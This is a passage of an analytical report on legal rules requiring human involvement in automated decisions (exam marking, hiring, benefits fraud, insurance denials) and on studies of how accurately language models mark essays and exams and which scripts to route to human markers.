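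Monitoring can also fail, even when the marking is simple. In June 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 over errors in IELTS, an English test that people use for visas and university admission. A computer marked the on-screen listening and reading papers without machine learning, by comparing responses with answers that human experts had set. Between August 2023 and September 2025 it marked 93,865 responses wrongly, in at most about 1.2% of the 7.7 million tests taken. 62,794 people got wrong results for those papers, and 21,717 of them later received a corrected overall score. Most of these scores went up, but 1,115 went down.

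Ofqual blamed inadequate monitoring and error detection, but did not suggest that a person should have marked each answer. Cambridge English noticed the errors only while updating its error-monitoring system, two years after they began. It then spent more than £6 million on corrections, compensation and other measures.

The case partly answers Bauckham's question about all the other candidates. Cambridge English could correct results for people who had never complained, presumably because it could compare every recorded response with the right answers. Essays marked by a model would have no answer key, so the board might have to pay examiners to read the scripts.

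## Human decision rules in hiring, public benefits and health insurance

Most rules in hiring, public benefits and health insurance are looser than Ofqual's rule that a person must mark exams. Some let an organisation choose between involving a person and offering safeguards, and others require a person only when the outcome is bad for the individual. These fields also have a longer record of what goes wrong, because organisations have for years used software to reject job applicants and accuse benefit claimants.

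### Hiring

UK employers, like UK schools, may let software decide alone if they offer an explanation and a human review. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed their software only supported human decisions. The ICO concluded that many were probably letting the software decide without realising it, so they had not set up the safeguards.

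Typically, the software calculates a "fit" score from a written application, a personality test or a game, and a hiring manager sees the scores on a dashboard. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though the manager clicked the button, so only some applicants for the same job may get a human decision.

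The number of applications explains much of this. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person more than 22 working weeks. The ICO says the employer must either pay for people to read them or accept that the software decides and offer the safeguards.

The ICO makes an exception for "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK. It says an automatic rejection based on such a question is not a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing. This reasoning is weak because the UK definition of a solely automated decision has no exemption for simple rules, and the ICO says elsewhere that designing a system does not count as taking part in its decisions. An applicant whose foreign qualification doesn't fit a yes-or-no question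 may need human review more than someone with a low personality score does.

The findings come from employers who volunteered to talk to the ICO, which did not audit them or look at what happened to applicants. The findings therefore don't show how common the problem is or how many good candidates were rejected. If anything, employers who volunteer are probably more careful than average. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

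EU employers may let software reject applicants on its own only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. Spain's data protection authority recently warned a company about a planned tool for scoring and ranking CVs, even though the company had said a human would always make the final decision. According to Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment*, the authority expects that person to reach an independent conclusion that the score has not determined in advance. More enforcement is likely, since in November 2026 the EDPB chose automated recruitment decisions as the topic of its coordinated action for 2027.

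### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 Michigan used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims, and let it handle nearly every step. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when they differed, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud and impose a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment.

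The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review of these findings, made public in December 2016, put the error rate at 93% for determinations the computer system had made. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said the fully automated system violated federal law and wanted every case re-examined (Michigan Public, 2016).

The state then reviewed more cases, including some in which an employee had played a part:

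| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | about 40,000 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | about 22,600 | 44% |

The error rate was roughly half as high when an employee was involved. This was not an experiment, and the cases that reached an employee may have differed from the rest, so we can't credit the whole difference to the employees. Even with their involvement, 44% of fraud accusations were wrong, so adding staff did not solve the agency's problem.

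The figures fit the earlier formula for when review reduces errors. If 85% of fraud findings are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 18% of the wrong ones removes more errors than they add, even if they also overturn every correct finding. Huq's warning about people who make good software worse hardly applies to software this inaccurate, but Michigan did not know how inaccurate it was until someone checked.

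Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims, and that many had to pay money back. The state agreed to reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office's figures were often annual. As Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported.

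Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000. Averaged over the year, that is A$500 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income stays the same all year, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

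The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging.

Australian social security law allowed the department to use computers to make decisions, but the Robodebt debts were unlawful because the department calculated them from averaged income. The lack of human oversight, which Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says distinguished Robodebt from earlier data matching, is only part of the explanation. An employee who checked the software's work would have found that it had correctly divided an annual income of $13,000 by 26 fortnights to get $500. To catch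 the mistake, the employee would have needed the person's payslips, or the authority to say that the department should not be averaging at all.

Robodebt also counts against the ICO's view that enforcing a fixed rule is not really deciding. The rule was simple arithmetic, but it produced wrong results for hundreds of thousands of people.

### What French and Italian courts require

France had barred public bodies from relying solely on automated profiles since 1978. A law of 2018 relaxed this and let them take many individual decisions by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, upheld the change on 12 June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC, partly because of the safeguards around it:

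- The public body must state that it used an algorithm and explain the main features on request. If it can't do so without revealing a secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- A person who appeals must get a new decision that does not rest solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.
- The body must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case.

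From the last point, the Council concluded that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the public body's control and approval. Essay-marking software that learned from old scripts and then stays unchanged does not revise its rules while marking, so the common description of this as a ban on machine learning goes too far. The software would be more likely to break this rule if the vendor replaced the underlying model during the exam season without telling anyone. Even an unchanged model might fail the requirement of a detailed explanation, since its designers may not know how it reached a particular mark.

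Since July 2020, a fully automated decision in France has been void if it does not mention the algorithm, an unusually strong sanction for breaching the notice requirement.

The Italian cases concern newly hired teachers whom the education ministry used an algorithm to assign to posts around the country after a school reform in 2015. Some ended up far from home while colleagues with lower rankings got the places they had wanted, and the ministry could not explain why. In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers. It recommended automation for large, repetitive procedures that involve no discretion, but it treated the algorithm itself as an administrative rule, which people must be able to understand and judges must be able to review in full.

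In a second teacher placement case that December (judgment 8472), the court added that an algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision. It required that someone in the process be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it. The court also held that the algorithm must not discriminate.

An automated decision about where to place a teacher is easier to check than an automated mark for a pupil's essay. Anyone who has the rules, rankings, preferences and vacancies can work out who should have got the post in Milan, so a judge could show that the algorithm had gone wrong. But a judge can't work out from a marking system's source code, even all of it, whether an essay deserved 61.

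### Denials of medical treatment

American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment because they consider it medically unnecessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Software can still help. The prohibition covers only outcomes that are bad for the patient, so it appears to allow automatic approvals.

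This is the rule most similar to Ofqual's. Insurers had already shown how such a rule can fail. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system to compare diagnoses with the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. The system set aside claims that did not match, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

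That adds up to about 100 hours of medical attention for 300,000 people, or 1.2 seconds each. A teacher who confirms 300 scripts in three hours spends 36 seconds on each essay, thirty times as long.

Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. That is a fair point about the harm, but patients could still be left with the bill, and it doesn't address the complaint that the doctors had not considered the cases. Many US states, including California, already required a doctor or similar professional to make such denials, and on paper Cigna's doctors had made each one.

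SB 1120 improves on a rule that requires only a signature because it lists what the professional must consider, and it covers reviews after treatment as well as before. It does not set a minimum review time. A regulator checking whether a doctor really considered a patient's history would be wise to ask for the system's time logs before reading the insurer's policy.

### California and Colorado from January 2027

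*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares two broader US regimes that take effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover hiring, lending, housing, healthcare and education, but they treat human involvement in almost opposite ways.

California's regulations apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can stay outside them by having a person who

1. knows how to interpret and use the output,
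2. reviews the output together with any other relevant information, and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

If nobody does all of this, the business must give notice beforehand, explain the decision on request, and let people either opt out of the software or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. One of the exceptions to the opt-out or appeal requirement covers software used solely to assess someone's ability to perform, for hiring or admissions, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

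Colorado's law applies whenever an output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a human review every output does not exempt the organisation. ZwillGen sees some room to argue otherwise if the reviewer looks at all the inputs and exercises independent judgement. An October draft of the state's rules made that argument harder by presuming influence whenever the decision-maker saw a score and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). This resembles the German presumption about credit scores, but a Colorado employer would face it even after interviewing every candidate.

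Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an organisation has 30 days after a bad outcome to explain the software's role. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", in which a reviewer with training and authority must consider the primary evidence and may not default to the system's output. But organisations owe this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that, under rules adopted on 19 November, the company must justify a refusal with specific evidence and can cite cost as one factor.

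Neither regime would help many students with a 58. California's regulations cover admissions, suspensions and expulsions, and credentials such as diplomas, so a mark that keeps someone from getting a diploma might qualify, but a slightly lower grade probably would not. The regulations also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, which leaves out public schools.

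Colorado's law has no size threshold and covers non-profit organisations, but the state's Department of Law has said that the law does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). That would seem to exclude public schools, although the statute refers to school districts' complaint procedures, which makes little sense if the law covers no district. A private college may use its existing procedures under FERPA, the federal law on student records. Those procedures generally let a student correct a wrongly recorded grade, but not dispute the judgement behind it. Colorado's own right to correct data also excludes scores, so the student would depend on the human review.

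Colorado's law may also take effect before anyone can enforce it. The company xAI is challenging it in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that request, or until about 17 December, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Individuals can't enforce the law themselves, because it creates no new right to sue, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give organisations 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix is possible.

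### The design differences that matter

These rules would lead to quite different results if applied to the student's essay. The table assumes that a school has adopted each design for grades.

| Design | Where it exists | What happens to the 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision | Ofqual's marking rule; SB 1120 for denials | A teacher must judge the essay before the mark counts |
| A person or safeguards | UK hiring; California in most cases | The school chooses between a real review and an explanation with a route to a person |
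| Review after a bad outcome | Colorado; French public bodies | The mark stands until the student objects |
| Notice without review | California's exception for ability tests; Colorado if review would be unreasonable | The student learns that software was involved, and the mark stands |

Requiring a person to make the decision offers the most protection on paper, but the example of Cigna's doctors shows how little effort an organisation needs to comply if nobody checks what the person did. The rule works better with a list of what the person must consider and some evidence that they considered it. Requiring a person only for unfavourable decisions, as SB 1120 does, saves a lot of work and has people decide the cases where mistakes harm the individual most, but nobody then checks for wrongly favourable decisions.

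In California and the UK, as under Article 22, the rules do not apply when a qualifying reviewer takes part in the decision, so organisations have an incentive to describe a hurried manager as a qualifying reviewer. Colorado's approach removes most of that incentive because the applicant gets an explanation whether or not a manager approved the decision.

A right to appeal does little for people who don't use it unless the organisation changes its practice when it loses. From 2017, members of Australia's appeals tribunal set aside individual Robodebt debts because income averaging could not prove that the person owed the money. The department applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed, and continued to raise the same kind of debt against other people for more than two years.

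## How accurate machine marks are, and which scripts should go to a person

Rules that require a person to be involved in grading matter more if the software is often wrong. Its error rate depends on the kind of work, the model and, more than one might expect, how researchers measure agreement.

### Measuring agreement

Most studies compare the machine's marks with marks that people gave the same work. They use some mix of these measures:

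- The correlation (*r*) shows how closely the two sets of marks follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. A rank correlation (*ρ*) compares only the order of the essays. R² is the square of *r*.
- The mean error is the average gap between the machine's mark and the person's, whichever is higher.
- Band agreement is the share of essays that get the same grade from both.
- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is agreement on an ordered scale, corrected for chance. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

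The formula for QWK is

*κ* = 1 − (sum of *w* × *O*) ÷ (sum of *w* × *E*).

For each pair of grades, *O* is the share of essays that got one grade from the person and the other from the machine. *E* is the share expected if the machine had assigned its grades at random. The weight *w* is the square of the distance between the grades, so a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one.

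In this invented example, each grade covers ten marks:

| | Marks for five essays | Correlation with teacher | Mean error | Right grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52, 58, 61, 66, 73 | | | |
| Software A | 42, 48, 51, 56, 63 | 1 | 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Software B | 62, 62, 62, 62, 62 | None | 6 | 2 of 5 |

Software A's marks correlate perfectly with the correct marks, but every grade it gives is wrong. Software B's marks don't distinguish between essays, yet it has a lower mean error and gets more grades right. A school could correct only A's marks, by adding ten to each.

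Automated markers with similar correlations to human marks can differ widely in how harshly they mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below it. Anyone choosing between those two by correlation would have picked Sonnet, at 0.53 against 0.50, even though its marks were further from the human average.

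Such harsh marking can wrongly fail many people. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human markers but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite, a cheap model. After Sunkavalli corrected the model's average using 100 essays that people had marked, wrongful fails dropped to 10% but wrongful passes rose to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

### Psychology and bioscience essays

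OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a Cambridge-led project, is the largest recent test on British university essays. For the study, 125 students at three universities volunteered 761 psychology essays that lecturers had already marked for credit. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and combined the three models' marks into a weighted average.

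| University | Essays | Same degree band as the lecturer | Mean error (out of 100) | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The software and the lecturer agreed on the band for about 44% of the 761 essays. Even a five-mark error is enough to move about half of all essays into another band, because most British degree bands are ten marks wide (a First starts at 70 and an upper second at 60). If anything, the figures slightly overstate the software's accuracy, because they include the essays that the researchers used to choose the best instructions.

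The differences between universities are harder to explain. OpRaise suggests assessment design, the courses and the student body as possible causes. Whatever the cause, a school can't treat a figure from Cambridge as evidence about its own essays.

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by researchers at Cardiff, Sheffield Hallam and Melbourne, points the same way. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays under four sets of conditions. The models' average marks ranged from 3.6 below the human average of 66.1 to 7.3 above it, but their marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. Showing the models examples of human marks, with or without the markers' feedback, helped only slightly and inconsistently.

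### Exams with short answers

Software marks more accurately when a question has a clear right answer. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to mark 60 handwritten computer graphics exams in a mix of Arabic and English, which took about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi had marked 20 of the papers blind for comparison. On those papers, the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, with the software giving 0.68 marks more than AlGhamdi on average.

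These are good results, but they come from 20 papers and one human marker, who also taught the course and wrote the exam. A quarter of the marks were for multiple-choice questions. 0.85 out of 20 is 4.25 out of 100, which is not far below the 5.2 that OpRaise found for essays at Cambridge. Correlation also depends on how widely the students' marks are spread, so comparing 0.97 with 0.65 may exaggerate the difference. The software was weakest on drawings, and it sometimes gave credit to answers that used the right keywords without showing understanding.

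*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, Durham University, 2026) compared how five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked physics questions, essays and plots. On school and textbook questions with an official solution to mark against, the models' marks had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with human marks. Their mean error was 6.5% to 11.2% of the available marks, compared with 5.1% for the human markers. The answers came from GPT-3.5 because student answers weren't available, and Yeadon and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit.

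They also gave the models solutions with deliberate errors, such as a flipped sign. The mean error rose to between 22% and 38%, because the models marked correct answers against these faulty solutions. A human examiner who noticed many good candidates "failing" the same question would probably check the mark scheme, but software that follows the scheme may apply the same mistake to everyone.

Proofs are harder to mark. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on about 28 discrete mathematics exams. Telling Gemini to be more generous with partial credit cut its mean error on the exam total from 12.66 marks to 8.00, but the correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34, meaning that Gemini became worse at telling strong students from weak ones.

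None of these studies used the strongest models on sale in December 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released better ones since. The error figures may therefore be too high for a system that a school could buy today. However, correlation and grade accuracy are mathematically different measures, so a high correlation does not guarantee correct grades from any model.

### How far human markers disagree

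It would be unfair to expect software to agree with a lecturer more closely than a second lecturer does, but how closely two lecturers agree varies greatly.

In the Durham study, five experienced markers independently marked the physics essays. Any two of them differed by 6.84 marks on average, and their rank correlation was only 0.054, so one marker's ranking of the scripts was almost no help in predicting another's. Most marks fell in a narrow range, which tends to lower the correlation, but the disagreement is still a reason to doubt that the teacher's 58 is the true mark.

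Trained raters working to a shared scheme do much better. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 American school essays, each marked by two trained people. The two people's marks correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, and their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The gap between the harshest and most lenient of the 11 models was 15% to 33% of the scale. The best models ranked the essays almost as well as the people did, but the best model made smaller errors than the second human on only one of four essay sets.

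So the same software could seem acceptable compared with Durham's essay markers and poor compared with a trained pair of markers. OpRaise judged that its result at Cambridge was close to what one would expect between two human markers, while its results at the other two universities fell short of that.

A noisy human baseline also makes it easy to look accurate. When Yeadon and colleagues showed the models five marked examples, the mean error on essays fell to between 3.0 and 5.9 marks, less than the gap between two humans. But the models' ranking of the scripts still bore almost no relation to the markers' average. They had learned roughly what marks people give, much like Software B, and not which essays deserve them. (The comparison also favours the models, because an average of five markers is a steadier target than any one of them.)

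### Marks pulled towards the middle

Both OpRaise and Kay and colleagues found that software gives weak essays too much and strong essays too little. Suppose the average mark is 62 and the software keeps 60% of each essay's distance from it:

machine mark = 62 + 0.6 × (deserved mark − 62)

An essay worth 75 is 13 marks above average. The software keeps 7.8 of those marks and gives it 69.8, just below the 70 needed for a First. An essay has to be worth more than 75.3 to reach 70, so every essay worth 70 to 75 loses its First. An essay worth 38 should fail, since the pass mark is 40, but it gets 47.6 and passes. An essay worth 58 gets 59.6 and still misses the higher grade.

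The ranking stays perfect in this example, and the school could recover the deserved marks by stretching the scale back out. In practice, software also makes random errors, and stretching enlarges them. Dividing by 0.6 turns a three-mark error into a five-mark error.

OpRaise found that the spread of the machine marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the lecturers' marks, depending on the model and university. Telling the models about the narrow spread and giving them the usual distribution of marks did not fix this. The effect was extreme in the bioscience study, where the models would give about 66 to an essay that the human marked at 50, and about 67 to one marked at 80.

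Part of this is probably a statistical illusion. A mark of 80 from one person often reflects a little luck with the marker as well as a good essay, so a second person would tend to mark the essay lower too. Kay and colleagues had only one human mark for each essay and deliberately picked essays from the extremes, which makes the illusion stronger. They suggest comparing the software with a consensus of several markers in future.

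Sunkavalli avoided the problem for the American essays by sorting them by the first rater's mark, then comparing the software's marks with the second rater's. The pull towards the middle remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other. It looks like a real fault of some systems on some tasks. A school would have to check for it on its own essays, preferably with two human marks for each.

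### Penalties for style

Software may also mark students down for style when only content should count. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 correct answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each one three times with the same content, adding grammar mistakes, informal language or the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Two models, explicitly told to ignore style, marked every version out of 10.

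| Rewritten essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | −0.60 | −0.30 |

On a scale of 100, the penalties for non-native phrasing in essays would be 13.5 and 9 marks, more than enough to lower someone's result by a grade. There was little or no penalty in mathematics and programming.

Both models are open models from 2024, well behind today's best, so the size of the penalty may be different in newer models. It is also hard to rewrite an essay in slang without weakening the argument a little. Jadhav and colleagues did not ask people to mark the rewritten versions blind, so it is possible that human markers would have taken off marks as well.

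OpRaise offers some evidence on this from newer models and real essays. Its models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary or had more complex sentences, whereas the lecturers' marks were almost unrelated to those features. The effects were small to medium, but they would still tend to count against a student with good ideas and plain English, and would reward padding.

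### Rules for choosing the scripts

If software marks only some scripts reliably, a school could have people mark the rest. This approach, called routing, uses a stated rule to send some cases to a person and leave the others to the machine. But nobody knows which marks are wrong until someone has checked them, so every rule relies on an indirect sign of error.

The software gives a confidence score for each mark, and scripts with confidence below a threshold go to a person. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes systems that use a trial set to choose a threshold that keeps errors within a limit. For example, people might mark 400 scripts that the software has also marked. If the software's grades are wrong for 3% of scripts with at least 95% confidence and 8% of those with at least 90%, a school that accepts an error rate of up to 5% would set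 the threshold at 95%.

Sending low-confidence answers to people can work for short-answer questions. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research in which doing so left no serious errors in roughly half of the test data. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) reports that quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between markers, was 0.347 higher for the answers the system kept than for those it passed to people.

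When a language model does the marking, the simplest way to choose scripts for human review is to ask the model how confident it is in each mark. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that this stated confidence predicted correct marks better than methods based on sampling several answers. But the stated figures cluster near the top of the scale, so a threshold of 80% might send very few scripts to a person.

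**Disagreement between models.** Several models mark each script, and a person marks those on which the models disagree. In OpRaise, all three models chose the same band for only 56% of the essays, so this rule would have sent about 335 of the 761 to lecturers. It could miss errors in the other 426, because the models agreed with each other more than with the lecturers and all three pulled marks towards the middle, so they could easily agree on the same wrong band. For example, an essay on the First World War written as an interrogation of a diplomat might get 58 from all three because they all failed to identify its conclusion.

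Running one model several times is weaker still. When OpRaise had each model mark 100 essays again over five days, between 84% and 99% of the marks were identical, depending on the model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-oss-120b mark 180 graduate reading reports three times each, and averaging the runs did not reliably bring the marks closer to the human ones. The bottom fifth of any single run included between 24% and 31% of the reports that people had graded lowest, compared with 20% expected by chance. Marks also shifted when a model could still see earlier reports in the same chat, so a school should start a new chat for each script.

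A small error matters most when it changes the grade, so a person marks every script close to a grade boundary. AlGhamdi's system flagged any script within two marks of a boundary, on a 20-mark exam with boundaries at 10, 14 and 17. This rule and a few other triggers flagged 46 of the 60 scripts.

Essays have the same problem. To be safe, the margin should be at least as large as the typical error, which was about five marks at Cambridge and Nottingham. But with boundaries at 40, 50, 60 and 70, a margin of five marks on either side would send every essay marked from 35 to 75 to a person. A margin of two marks would save work and still catch the student with 58, but it would fail badly if the software pulled marks towards the middle. In the earlier example, an essay worth 71 gets 67.4, which is too far from 70 to trigger a check, so the student would lose a First.

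In a **random audit**, people mark a random sample of the scripts that no rule has flagged, without seeing the machine's marks. Of the four methods, only this one can find mistakes the software makes confidently, unanimously and far from any boundary. It does little for the individual student, whose script will probably not be in the sample. It mainly shows whether the other rules are working.

The sample needs to be fairly large. If a school audits 100 of 600 unflagged scripts and finds no wrong grades, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 18 scripts. A school should also repeat the check whenever the model changes. On the Brazilian essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a class could have seemed to get much worse just because the model had changed. Sunkavalli calculates that marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually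 have revealed four of the five version changes in the study.

### The ETH Zürich calculus exam

*Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) gives the clearest account of the trade-offs in sending scripts to a person. In the study, GPT-5 marked the handwritten answers of 342 first-year students at ETH Zürich, a technical university in Switzerland. Teaching assistants had already marked the same answers, and the study treated their marks as correct.

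The exam had 18 small items, such as computing a determinant, and the routing worked item by item. A statistical model first estimated the chance that a given student would get a given item right:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a* × (*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the student's ability, estimated from all their answers, *b* is the difficulty of the item, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong students from weak ones. The software gives the item a score *s* from 0 to 1, and the risk of accepting that score is |*s* − *p*|, the gap between it and the expected score *p*. The software kept an item only if the risk was below a limit and the score was at or above a minimum, and all other items went to a person.

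| Rule | R² with the assistants' marks | Share of items left to the software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 100% |
| Risk up to 0.3, no minimum score | 0.89 | 81% |
| Risk up to 0.2, minimum score 0.1 | 0.95 | About 30% |

Kortemeyer and colleagues consider 0.85 good enough for feedback but not for an important exam. Reaching 0.95 required people to do about 70% of the marking. The researchers had got better results on earlier physics and chemistry exams, and they blame some of the shortfall on this exam. The handwritten part counted for few points, so many students skipped questions, and others wrote their answers on the wrong page.

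The middle setting has a flaw that the table does not show. Suppose a strong student has a 90% chance of solving an item and a weak student has a 10% chance. Both solve it, but the software wrongly gives them zero. The risk is 0.9 for the strong student, so a person checks the answer and can restore the point, but it is only 0.1 for the weak student, so that zero stands. The rule makes weak students less likely to have a wrong zero corrected because of how they answered other items.

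A minimum score solves this. The software gave partial credit in only 8% of cases, so any minimum above zero sends everything it marked wrong to a person. The software can then award a point but almost never refuse one, much like the rules that let software approve medical treatment but not deny it. This is largely why the strict setting requires so much human marking, and the extra work looks justified. AlGhamdi describes an earlier ETH Zürich study in which GPT-4 marked thermodynamics exams. About 95% of the students it passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of those who deserved to.

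### Whether the machine has decided an unread script

Suppose a school's rule sends 400 of 1,000 history scripts to teachers and records the software's marks for the other 600. People wrote the rule, chose the threshold and audited a sample, but none of that counts as taking part in deciding an individual student's grade. The UK regulator's draft guidance excludes both system design and spot checks from human involvement. It makes sense to judge the two groups separately, as with the scholarship competition in which teachers read only a shortlist. If the grade has a significant effect, the 600 students received a solely automated decision, however accurate their marks were.

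An EU school would therefore need one of the exceptions in Article 22 for those 600 scripts, and a UK school would have to give those students an explanation and a review on request. Ofqual bars this arrangement for GCSEs and A levels because it does not allow software to be the sole marker.

Routing by item, as at ETH Zürich, is less clear-cut because the result depends on how strict the setting is. With the strict setting, people would mark about 12 or 13 of a typical student's 18 items, including nearly all those on which the student lost points, so a person would have considered the reasons for a bad grade. With the looser setting, people would see only three or four items, and a student could fail on zeros that nobody had looked at.

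Whichever rule a school uses, it should tell each student whether a person read their work. Otherwise students marked only by machine, who have the best reason to ask for a review, will not know that no person read their work.

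## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Sending a script to a teacher protects the student only if the teacher notices what the software got wrong. Nearly all the rules on human involvement assume that reviewers will notice, but hardly any require institutions to check whether they do.

By the earlier formula, review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more wrong marks than they spoil right ones. Suppose software marks 1,000 scripts and gets 80 wrong, and a school can choose between two reviewers (the figures are invented):

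| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks corrected | 40 of 80 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Right marks spoiled | about 18 of 920 (2%) | about 28 of 920 (3%) |
| Wrong marks at the end | about 58 | about 84 |
| Share of all marks changed | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Share of changes that were corrections | 68% | 47% |

Reviewer B leaves more wrong marks than the software did. B changes right marks to wrong ones only slightly more often than A does, but there are 920 right marks, so these errors add up. B would reduce the number of wrong marks only if the software got more than one mark in 11 wrong, compared with one in 26 for A.

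Review reduces errors only if the figure in the last row is above 50%, not counting changes from one wrong mark to another.

### Bad advice accepted, good advice rejected

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, the best-known critic of these rules, surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials still have discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably meet any of them.

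Research shows that people sometimes trust the machine too much and sometimes too little. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often detain defendants whom a risk assessment tool recommends releasing. Several studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

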